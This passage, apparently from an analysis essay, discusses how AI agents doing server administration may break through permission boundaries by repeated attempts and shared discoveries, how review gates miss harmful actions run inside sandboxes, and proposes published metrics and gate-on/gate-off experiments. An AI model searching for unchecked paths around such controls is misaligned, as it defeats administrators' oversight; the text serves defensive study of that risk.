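If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of breaking through (q), a thousand attempts have a 63% chance of at least one success. A boundary that withstands an occasional attempt may therefore fail against a model that tries constantly. Cutting the number of attempts a hundredfold, roughly the effect OpenAI claims for its production harness and system prompt, would lower that chance to 1%. These figures assume that attempts are independent, but real ones aren't. When agents share discoveries, as OpenAI's did, q rises with each discovery.

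The case for outside limits is stronger when the administrator can name the action in advance. If the agent's account has no right to stop firewalld, directly or through another program, the agent's training hardly affects whether it can. Training matters more for actions that the limits have to permit, and for how often the agent looks for a gap in those limits. But training is hard to inspect from outside, and an administrator usually can't change it, whereas she can remove a `sudo` entry the same day.

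OpenAI also raises a third possibility, slowing the growth of the models' capabilities when safeguards can't keep up. This would help both sides, but the decision belongs to the companies that build the models, not the people who run servers.

### Numbers that companies could publish

Figures from deployed products would do the most to settle the dispute. For each version and configuration, a company would have to publish how many actions its agents took, how many of these were checked, how many were blocked, and how many harmful actions got through. It should report coding and server administration separately, because CARE's false blocks differed widely between kinds of work.

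Blocked actions are easy to count because the gate logs them. It doesn't log the harmful actions it misses, so to count those the company would need an independent record of what happened on the machine, such as one from guardscope's kernel sensor, and people to examine a random sample. Most Codex actions run inside the sandbox and never go to the reviewer, so a missed-action rate would also have to count any harmful actions among those.

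Researchers could separate the effect of limits from the effect of training by running the LITMUS requests on the same machines with the gates on and off, using models with different safety training. They would need to add legitimate administration tasks, or a system that refuses everything would score best. They should also let the agent continue after a denial. If models with good and bad records did equally little harm with the gates on, developers could rely mostly on outside limits to prevent harm. If the models with bad records kept finding paths that no control checked, developers would have to rely more on training.
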